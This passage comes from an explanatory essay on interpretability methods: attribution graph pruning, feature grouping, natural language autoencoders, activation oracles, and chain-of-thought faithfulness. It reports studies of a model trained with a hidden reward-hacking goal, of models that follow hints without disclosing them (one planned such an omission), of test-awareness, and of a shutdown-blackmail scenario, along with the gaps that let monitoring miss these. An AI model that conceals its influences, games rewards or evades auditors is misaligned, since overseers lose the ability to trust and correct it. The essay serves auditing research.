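With the default thresholds, the program typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of connections by a factor of about 500, depending on the length of the prompt. The result often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve the important paths while keeping the graph small enough to interpret.

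They also published the results of four node thresholds on another acronym prompt, about a fictional "International Advanced Security Group":

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts of the graph that a reader can still inspect. Error nodes and deleted nodes both lower it. The first 27 nodes bring the score to 0.58, the next 28 add 0.12, the next 82 add 0.13 and the last 99 add only 0.04. Each added node contributes less on average, but these figures give no particular reason to stop at 80%. A reader who wants the main mechanism could reasonably choose 27 nodes, and someone looking for a rare cause could choose 236.

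### When a small feature matters

Suppose an auditor asks an AI assistant to delete a company's audit logs, and the assistant answers "No". Suppose also that seven features influence this answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, we give their influence as shares that add up to 1.

| Feature | Influence | Running total | Kept at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to delete something | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
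| Audit logs | 0.25 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Say "No" | 0.12 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Company policy | 0.08 | 0.85 | No |
| This looks like a test | 0.06 | 0.91 | No |
| Formal wording | 0.05 | 0.96 | No |
| Computers | 0.04 | 1.00 | No |

The published rule keeps the first three features, which total 0.77. The fourth would raise the total to 0.85, past the threshold, so the program drops it and everything below it. The rule for connections also keeps the connection that crosses the threshold. Applied to nodes, that rule would keep four features here.

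From the pruned graph, the auditor would conclude that the assistant refused because the request was to delete audit logs. But she wants to know whether it would also refuse when it didn't suspect a test, and the program has deleted the only feature relevant to that question. She would need a threshold of at least 91% to keep that feature.

A feature with 6% of the influence could still decide the answer if "No" was only slightly more likely than "Yes". Lindsey and colleagues found a real case in which a weak path mattered. They studied a model whose hidden goal was to satisfy known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

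In the attribution graph, the path from the features for these biases was quite weak, and several unrelated paths promoted "Chocolate" more strongly. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". They pushed the features below zero, which is a harsher test than switching them off, so the result doesn't prove that the model would have answered differently without them. But it does show that low influence in the graph is a poor reason to assume a feature is harmless.

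Such omissions are harder to catch because the program ranks features by numbers alone, and researchers mostly study the ones left after pruning. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) prunes first because interpreting features that are irrelevant to the behavior takes a lot of resources. But a program that prunes features before anyone has read their labels can't keep one because it is labeled "this looks like a test".

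Pruning also happens before grouping, so a concept that the replacement model has split into several features is more likely to be cut. Suppose the last three features in the table were all versions of "this looks like a test" and didn't influence one another. Together they would have 0.15 of the influence and rank third. Grouping first would have kept the concept, since 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15 add up to exactly 0.80.

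Filtering out "boring" features has a similar risk. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that future work could exclude features that are active on every prompt of the same type. In the model with the hidden goal, Lindsey and colleagues found that the main feature for reward-model biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, whatever the subject. A filter that removed the features common to those dialogues would have removed the evidence of the hidden goal.

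### Labels and groups made by hand

Hundreds of nodes are still too many for a published figure, so researchers label and group them. The easiest features to label respond to a particular word in the prompt or promote a particular word in the output. To label the more abstract features in between, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the texts that activate each one, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. They sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable.

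They then merged related features into groups called supernodes, each shown as a box in the diagram. The three "Digital" features from the acronym prompt share one box. The finished diagram has three main paths, one each for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right position, and these promote "say DAG". Other boxes represent that the text is in an acronym and that the prompt has already supplied the N.

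The boxes look alike but contain different numbers and kinds of features. The box for saying D first contains six features, and the box for saying A second contains only one. In a diagram explaining why the model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, one box combines features for the name "Michael", for Jordan himself and for other celebrities. It also includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". The researchers include such a feature in a group if some aspect of it is relevant to the prompt.

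Researchers use their judgment to group features, with no fixed rule. They may group features that respond to similar text, promote similar words or have similar connections, depending on which similarity matters for the claim they want to illustrate. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective" and leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

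Because researchers choose how to label and group the parts of a diagram, they could draw the one they expected to see. Lindsey and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing their labels and groups before they test the effects of suppressing the groups. They also publish interactive versions of the graphs, where readers can see what a box contains or what was left out of the diagram.

The completeness scores in the threshold table don't apply to the published diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to calculate how much of the output a diagram explains, because diagrams often leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting. So the last and most severe cut, a person's selection of what to show, is the only one that isn't measured. Even a count of how many of the pruned graph's nodes appear in the diagram would help.

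### What a higher threshold can't bring back

Raising both thresholds to 100% would restore every node and connection in the raw graph, but not anything that graph lacked.

One gap is the computation done through attention, as in the multiple-choice question about the Second World War. Anthropic's later research on attention, described above, can fill some of these gaps.

Another approach is to simplify attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports training GPT-2, an older language model, further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. In ten pruned graphs, accounting for 90% of the attention effects took 16.1 times fewer pairs of text positions in the retrained model than in the ordinary one. The diagrams describe the retrained model, so they are useful to an auditor only if people use that model.

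Reconstruction error also limits the graph, and only a better replacement model would remedy it. A higher threshold would restore any error nodes that the program had deleted, but they would be no easier to read. With the largest replacement models, the average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on 100 prompts. The best design had a replacement score of 0.617, meaning that about 62% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt entirely through features, while the other 38% ran through error nodes. Its completeness score was higher, at 0.902, because that measure gives partial credit for paths that are only partly explained. Reporting only the higher figure makes the graph look much more complete.

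Inactive features, such as the "can't answer" features described earlier, are missing from the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues found those by comparing pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about a made-up "Michael Batkin", and looking for features active on at least one of them. To use this method, the auditor would compare a prompt that looks like a test with one that doesn't.

### How well the diagrams hold up

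Researchers test a graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. In their broadest check, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, switched off each feature in their graphs and measured how much the later features changed. On average, the rank correlation between a feature's influence on another feature in the graph and the effect of switching it off was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly.

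This figure concerns the effects of features on one another. The researchers report that influence predicted effects on the output better than a feature's direct connection or activation level did. In the three examples they plotted of effects between features, few pairs had both low influence and a large effect. This is good evidence for ranking by influence in general, but it doesn't rule out exceptions, which are what an auditor looking for a hidden motive needs to find.

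The tests of individual diagrams are less demanding than they may appear. While attention stays fixed, a feature's direct effects on the next features are almost certain to match the graph, because of how the researchers calculate those effects. The tests are more informative about whether the effects continue through later steps. The researchers also chose the strength of each change by trial and error, and typically picked the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Reversing the single feature for saying A as the second letter had only a minor effect on "DAG", and they had to set the feature to negative five times its original strength to see a clear effect.

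Such a test may confirm only part of a diagram. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59, and its graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the path for the last digit weakened, while the path for size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By that logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The test confirmed that the paths are separate, but not a detailed account of how they produce a digit.

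When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original and replacement models in the same way, the resulting changes were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but errors built up over the following layers. The last steps of a long causal chain therefore need more testing than the first.

These checks apply only to graphs that researchers could interpret. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of their prompts, but this is a rough impression that they say is hard to quantify.

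A graph that lacks an expected feature is also hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have had no feature for the planned word. They warn that a safety audit based on their method would have a very significant chance of missing the computation that mattered. An auditor therefore learns very little from finding no sign of "this looks like a test" in a graph.

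### Automating the groups

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for making these graphs with publicly available models. Researchers elsewhere have since applied the method to other kinds of systems, often with similar filters. *DifFRACT* (2026) keeps the 80% and 98% thresholds for an image generator. After pruning, its graphs had a median of 310 nodes for features in the image-processing part of the network and 493 for features in the text-processing part, although the text graphs were smaller before pruning. The same thresholds can therefore produce diagrams of different sizes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers models that take both pictures and text, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

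Methods for grouping features have changed more. Grouping by hand takes up to two hours per graph, and *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that different researchers produce inconsistent categories. The paper instead groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts. On one measure of whether the features in a group respond most strongly to the same words, these groups scored 2.3 times as high as groups based on geometric similarity.

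*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, by what they do on a set of prompts. The program records which input words activated each neuron and which output words the neuron promoted or suppressed. It groups two neurons only if they are similar in both respects, so it rarely mixes neurons with opposite effects. Language models then write labels, and the program scores each label by how well another model can use it to predict the neurons' behavior.

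On questions about state capitals, the automatic labels predicted which words activated a group about as well as human labels did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and they predicted the group's effect on the output better (0.81 against 0.65). The human label was better for some groups, including "say Austin". A person still has to choose the number of groups, which largely determines how detailed the diagram is.

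*ADAG* also prunes differently, keeping every neuron whose contribution is above a fixed fraction of the output score (0.5% by default) instead of stopping at a cumulative total. If influence in the audit-log example could be treated the same way, all seven features would stay. With a fixed cutoff, large features don't crowd out small ones, but the cutoff doesn't control how many features are kept.

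A simpler method is to have a language model sort the features into groups using their descriptions. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in graphs from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. GPT-5 mini then named groups based on the 50 most influential features, sorted the rest in batches of 50, and merged or deleted groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

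The researchers compared the results with human groupings of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read the description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with human groups and 81% with automatic groups made from the top 50 features. When it had to pick out matching text instead, it scored about 82% with both. These tests show that the groups are coherent and easy to describe, but not that they capture the mechanism. A group that a language model made may also be easier for another language model to recognize.

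A better test used 100 questions with a known intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas example. The program found a group for that step in 97 of them. In two of the others it missed the relevant features, and in one the pruned graph didn't contain any. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. But the researchers knew what to look for in these questions. On arithmetic, the program's labels were too coarse to capture the structure that people had already found. The program also doesn't use information about where a feature sits in the network or how it connects to the others.

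Researchers can also automate the choice of which graphs a person sees. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another language model rate how interesting the graphs were. The researchers reviewed ten and found two worth presenting. In one, the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text never mentioned water. When allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it had planned the river's name. A person would have been unlikely to find this example by reading 1,000 graphs, but the contents of the other 990 are unknown because nobody read them.

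The threshold is still chosen by hand. Patel and colleagues set it at 70% for the comparison with human groups and at 40% for the state capitals and Wikipedia. In the audit-log example, the published rule at 40% would keep only "request to delete something".

The low cost of describing and sorting features with a language model suggests a way to protect small but important ones. At 60 cents for 585 features, processing all of the roughly 5,000 features active on a 50-token prompt would cost about $5. An auditor could have a language model label every feature before pruning and keep any that match a list of concerns, such as tests, deception or hidden goals, regardless of their influence. This would work only if the labels were accurate. The current instructions also tell the language model to leave out features that seem irrelevant to the prompt, so it might drop a feature about being tested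 when the prompt is a question about audit logs.

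## What gets left out when a language model writes the explanation?

Some methods use a language model only to label and sort the parts of an attribution graph. In others, the model writes the whole explanation, so it also selects which facts to include. Its selection depends on what its developers trained or told it to do, which is often something other than answering the reader's question.

### Descriptions that let another model rebuild an activation

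Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn activations into ordinary English. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it, and here the compressed version is a short text. The method works as follows:

1. The model under study reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
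2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five snippets describing it.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the snippets and produces an activation.
4. A program measures the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Training corrects the reconstructor to reduce this distance and rewards the verbalizer when it is small.

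The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and a score of 1 is a perfect copy. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so converting to English and back lost 20% to 40% of the variation.

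This score doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garble while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first train the verbalizer on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next words of a passage. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style. The descriptions thus start out as one model's guesses about what helps another model predict text, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

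After that, the reward is higher for descriptions that give more information about the activation, whether or not anyone needs it. The auditor, for example, wanted to know whether an assistant refused to delete audit logs because it suspected a test. Suppose that four separate patterns make up the variation in the assistant's activation: the request to delete something (50%), the subject of audit logs (30%), formal wording (15%) and the suspicion of a test (5%). If the description has room for only three, the highest-scoring one leaves out the suspicion and scores 0.95. Including the suspicion instead of the formal wording would answer the auditor's question but lower the score to 0.85.

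Real training runs show signs of this conflict. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and scored the descriptions on several tasks during training. Scores on every task rose during the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at naming a plausible method for a math problem the model had solved without writing out its work. They also got worse at indicating when a piece of prose was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for rebuilding the activation may have replaced less useful ones.

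The descriptions can still contain things that the model would not report itself. In the same study, Qwen3-8B was nearly always more accurate at estimating a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. Anthropic also gave the tool to an automated auditor investigating the model with a hidden goal and a preference for chocolate. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with this tool, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

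Our auditor would be most interested in how often the descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They did so on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding tasks, but in less than 1% of real conversations. To check this measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts in eleven evaluations to be more realistic, and it fell or stayed level in all of them. They warn against reading the percentages as the model's own estimate of the chance that it is being tested.

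### Invented details

Some of what the verbalizer writes is false. When given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the input "at a substantial rate" for the Claude models, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) independently measured the problem in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They had a language model split each description into claims and compare them with the passage. The passage contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims, depending on the model. When they repeated the training on three open models, this share rose as reconstruction improved.

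These figures probably overstate how much is wrong. The judge saw only the text up to the recorded activation, so it may have marked correct claims about what the model expected next as unsupported. But many claims were clearly wrong. For example, one passage gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead.

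A description like that can still get a high reward, because a wrong name in the right place may help the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that a text has enough information to identify an activation. The philosopher Keith Donnellan made a similar point about how people use descriptions. "The man drinking a martini" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related method whose descriptions identified the correct activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. The method's developer took this as a sign that converting activations to text and back worked, but not that the descriptions were good.

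Two experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show that the descriptions aren't arbitrary. In the first, deleting a true claim from a description damaged reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true. In the second, the researchers took a description suggesting that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit" and changed it to refer to a mouse. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to Claude's own activation. About half the time, the line then ended with "mouse" or "house".

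This is good evidence that the activation influences the rhyme, but weaker evidence that "plan" is the right word for it in the description. Šekrst and Geld object to similar wording in another experiment, where an edit about rewards changed the model's behavior and the researchers inferred that the description had correctly identified a belief. The edited state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce a certain output.

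The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving little weight to single claims. A claim deserves more trust if it recurs at several neighboring tokens, since true claims recurred more often than false ones. Readers can check statements about the passage against the passage itself, but they can't check statements about what the model was thinking that way, so Anthropic tries to corroborate those with other methods before relying on them. Even if the claims about the text are reliable, the claims about thinking, which are the ones an auditor cares about, may not be.

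To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing penalized them during training, but this made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean language program that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary verbalizer's description named Berkeley and Loyola, both wrong. The penalized verbalizer's description referred to an academic event at a "likely university setting", which avoids the error but tells the reader much less. Applying the penalty only in a short final phase worked better, making claims more accurate with a small increase in vagueness.

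The method also describes only the tokens and layer that researchers choose. In one safety test, Claude learned that an engineer planned to shut it down, and it had a chance to blackmail him. Claude sometimes wrote openly that the scenario looked like a test, but the descriptions revealed this suspicion less often than reading its responses did. The researchers had sampled 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and even descriptions of tokens next to the open statement didn't mention the suspicion. For the model with the hidden goal, descriptions from an autoencoder at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive that linked them.

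An auditor can rarely read every description. Each token's description is about 500 tokens long, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens, roughly the practical limit, would produce five million tokens of description. The auditor would need another language model to summarize them, and that summary could leave out more information.

### Answering a question about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes in activations and a question the reader chooses to ask about them, then writes an answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about instructions that another model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the recorded activations.

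The oracles could then answer questions unlike those in their training. One test used models that give clues to a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. An auditor who relied on the oracle's answer would still be wrong about four times out of five.

Relevance is less of a problem here because the question specifies what the oracle should keep. But the oracle nearly always answers, whether or not the activation contains the information. Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles, which were correct on 17% to 65% of samples, and notes that current oracles lack the confidence estimate an auditor needs.

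The wording of the question can determine the result. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used activations from passages in which a model had already recommended walking. The oracle got 2 of 16 right when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and 7 when asked what the model was recommending. It got 11 when asked whether the model would say "walk or drive", but guessing between those two options would get about 8. An auditor who had tried only the first wording might have concluded that the activations contained no decision.

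A question can also suggest its own answer. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people writing in English. Using natural language autoencoders, researchers found that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it switched languages. This led them to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask about this. If someone had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, a "yes" might have been a guess prompted by the question.

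An auditor could use the autoencoder to look for something unexpected and the oracle to follow up on a specific concern. However, agreement between them is weak confirmation if the auditor's question to the oracle repeats what the autoencoder suggested.

### When a model reports its own reasoning

The model that produces the answer also writes the chain of thought, so no separate verbalizer is needed. To find out what the chain of thought omits, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favors option B. If the model chooses B only when the hint is present, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

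Anthropic researchers ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Earlier kinds of model probably mentioned hints even less often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such cues significantly more often than models without that training.

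*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a larger experiment, run in December 2025 with 11 models and 9,154 trials. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. When the prompt asked only for step-by-step thinking, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Excluding one model with very few trials, rates ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding a note that researchers were monitoring the reasoning made no significant difference. When a follow-up message asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time.

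Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The follow-up question doesn't establish this, because the original question was still in the conversation and a model could have found the hint by rereading it. The 20.7% also covers all trials, including those in which the hint had no influence on the answer, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 25%, which covers only hints that changed the answer.

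Telling the models to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100%. But in a control with no hints, the same instruction produced apparent reports 68.2% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the software matched words such as "hint" and "notice" and would count a truthful reply like "I notice no hints" as a report. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models 23.7 points more likely to follow a hint, perhaps because it drew attention to the hints.

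### Thinking text and the visible answer

Many models write their chain of thought in a separate channel before answering the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the chain of thought with the answer in 10,506 cases where one of 12 open models had chosen the wrong answer suggested by a hint. Software searched each text for words related to the hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
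|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read the thinking would have found these words in 88% of cases, compared with 33% for someone who read only the answer. The share with the words only in the thinking differed widely between models, at 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Part of this gap is due to the difference in length. Thinking text is usually thousands of tokens long, so it may contain some of the search words by chance, especially ordinary ones such as "source", "pattern" and "sequence". In the models with the widest gaps, the visible answer was most often a single letter, which mentions neither the hint nor any other reason.

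Some answers omitted the hint and also gave an argument that was not in the model's thinking. On one medical question, DeepSeek R1's thinking included the fact that high blood sugar supported option B. Its final answer was D, as the hint suggested, supported by a plausible argument about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in the thinking. If a lender used a model like this to write its refusal letters, an applicant might receive a sensible reason that had played no part in the decision. The lender would then break the American rule requiring it to name the factors it actually scored.

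The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), reports that DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced it, nearly double the 39% Anthropic reported. The paper offers three likely reasons: its hints were more explicit, the developer may have updated the model, and its judge accepted a broader range of statements as an acknowledgment. A percentage from one of these studies is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model acknowledges its influences in general. Comparisons between models or kinds of text within one study are safer.

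### Why influences go unmentioned

One explanation is that a model doesn't need to mention a hint to use it, because copying an answer that the prompt marks as correct takes no written steps. If the hint were a long calculation whose result gave the answer, the model would probably have to write some of it down. On this view, a chain of thought can omit simple influences and still be a useful record of complicated ones. Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that these texts can be highly informative despite such omissions. But the argument shows only that mentioning the hint is unnecessary. In Young's cases, the thinking text usually contained words related to the hint, even though the hints were simple.

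Young offers a different hypothesis for the visible answers. Developers often reward reasoning models only for a correct final answer, so nothing in training encourages a model to explain in that answer how it got the result. The 2025 comparison of reasoning models with older ones suggests that similar rewards make models more faithful. The two ideas are compatible because the comparison examined the models' reasoning, while Young's hypothesis is about the answers users see. Neither study varied the rewards to test its idea.

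A more worrying possibility is that models leave things out to conceal them. This may explain some cases, but the evidence doesn't support it as the general explanation. In one case, the thinking text of GPT-OSS-120B included a plan not to state in its final reasoning that the suggested option was false. Young found that when the hint was a stolen answer key, words referring to it appeared only in the thinking in 62.7% of cases, compared with 38.7% for a professor's opinion. That difference is consistent with models hiding something embarrassing, but the highest rate, 72.2%, was for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, which is hardly shameful. Mehta's models also owned up readily, which would be unlikely if they were intent on concealment.

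The model may also have no access to the influence. That could explain some of the 11.8% of cases with no related words in either text, although the search would also have missed paraphrases. Young recommends monitoring activations in these cases. Bazzani and Mossing tested a similar approach, using descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations to judge whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method raised the score after the first 100 rounds. They suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint. They note that CHIVE, a separate test of such tools, found them no better than reading the transcript for predicting how a changed prompt would affect a model.

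### Summaries in place of the full reasoning

Users of commercial models often see a summary of the model's thinking along with the answer. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, it said it would hide the raw chain of thought and show a summary written by a model, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

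The last reason was that OpenAI wanted to be able to search the reasoning for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. It argued that this works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so it did not want to train the reasoning to follow its content policies or please users. It also did not want to show users reasoning without that training. OpenAI said that, to partly make up for hiding the reasoning, it taught the model to repeat useful ideas from it in the answer.

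Anthropic adopted summaries of its models' thinking with Claude 4 in May 2025. A smaller model condenses the thinking when it is long, which Anthropic said was necessary about 5% of the time. Developers who needed the full text could ask Anthropic's sales team for access. Anthropic wrote in its developer documentation that one reason for the summaries was to prevent misuse, and that the model doing the thinking does not see them. Google introduced summaries for its Gemini models the same month and said that they organize the raw thoughts under headings, with key details and any tool use.

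Hiding a model's reasoning to protect a competitive advantage serves the company, as keeping a points table secret serves a lender. The monitoring argument is better because a model that learns to make its reasoning presentable may also learn to leave things out of it. But hiding the reasoning protects users only if the company monitors it and acts on what it finds. A user who wants to know why she received a particular answer still has only the summary.

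None of the three announcements specifies what a summary must keep. Based on Young's figures, a summarizer that kept every reference to a hint could show it to users in up to 88% of the cases where a model followed one. If the summarizer were told to report only the main steps of the argument, users might never see the reference. Either way, they would see a fluent account of the reasoning, and people in the 559-person study trusted an AI more when they saw such a summary.

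A provider could instruct the summarizer to keep any mention of an outside suggestion, a suspected test or a rule that shaped the answer. This should be easier than asking a model to report its own influences, since the summarizer only has to find statements in an existing text. The summary would still miss any influence that isn't mentioned in the thinking.

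## How can a selection of true facts mislead?

A summary can leave a reader with a wrong belief even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a second applicant has three factors against him in the lender's points table: a high card balance (B, 25 points), a missed payment (C, 20 points) and a recent change of address (D, 10 points). His total is 55, so the lender refuses him.

### A decisive factor below the cut

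The lender's software keeps the two largest contributions, so his letter lists B and C. Both counted against him, and together they make up 82% of his points. But they total only 45 points, which is under the limit of 50. Without the change of address, the lender would have approved him.

D also counted against the first applicant, but leaving it off her list did little harm because she would still have had 80 points without it. A factor worth 10 points can therefore be negligible for one person and decisive for another, so a cutoff based only on size can't separate the two cases. Ranking the factors by their effect on the decision instead of the score would have avoided this problem. The second applicant reaches 50 points only with all three factors, so each one changes the decision in a third of the orders in which they can be added, and all three get the same Shapley value.

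A longer list would help him too. The American guidance on credit refusals leaves room for four reasons, enough for all of his. But the problem returns when an applicant has more than four. If four factors are worth 12 points each and a fifth is worth 3, a letter with four reasons omits the fifth, even though the lender would have approved the applicant without that factor.

If the second applicant only wants to reapply, the short letter tells him enough to succeed, because paying off his card would bring him down to 30 points whether or not he knows about D. But suppose that landlords in his area offer people of his ethnic background shorter leases, so they move more often. The change of address then partly stands in for a trait that lenders may not use, and in his case it made the difference between approval and refusal. The letter gives neither him nor a regulator any reason to ask about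 the change of address.

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) suggests how strongly such an omission can affect readers. In its experiment on bail decisions, experts in law and criminal justice considered a model that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant was a risk. They were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw an explanation that left out race and gender than if they saw the model itself.

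The explanation in this experiment was a separate set of rules that closely matched the model's outputs, so it did more than omit items from a true list. The lender's letter is a milder case, but in both, one input can stand in for another because the two are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can reproduce every output of a model without mentioning the inputs that would make people distrust it, so a check that only compares outputs would miss the omission.

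### What readers add to a short list

Readers also draw conclusions that a list doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people do when an explanation doesn't contain something they want to know. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three explanations of one applicant's score. One listed how much each factor had contributed, and another gave the smallest set of changes that would produce a better score. The third used curves to show how the score would change if one factor varied and the rest stayed the same.

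The researchers asked people which factors had mattered most, whether a given factor had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could change to reach a score of 50. No explanation contained the answers to all four questions. People generally read the explanations correctly, but when an answer was missing, they rarely noticed and instead worked one out from their own assumptions about how the explanation worked.

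Seven of the nine thought the factors in the smallest set of changes were the most important in the original decision. The first loan applicant is a counterexample, since {B,C} is a smallest set of changes for her but leaves out her largest factor. All nine assumed that the curves for one applicant would hold for others. Seeing the three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these beliefs, because people often picked the one they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm it.

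Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Each saw either the list of contributions or the curves, with a brief note on what the explanation showed. About two-thirds of them also practiced with a chatbot. One version told people when a question went beyond the explanation, and why. The other version did the same and then showed a further explanation that could answer the question. Everyone then took a test without the chatbot. Six of its ten questions had no answer in the explanation, and the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People gave that response to the following shares of those six questions:

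| | List of contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that stated the limits and added an explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

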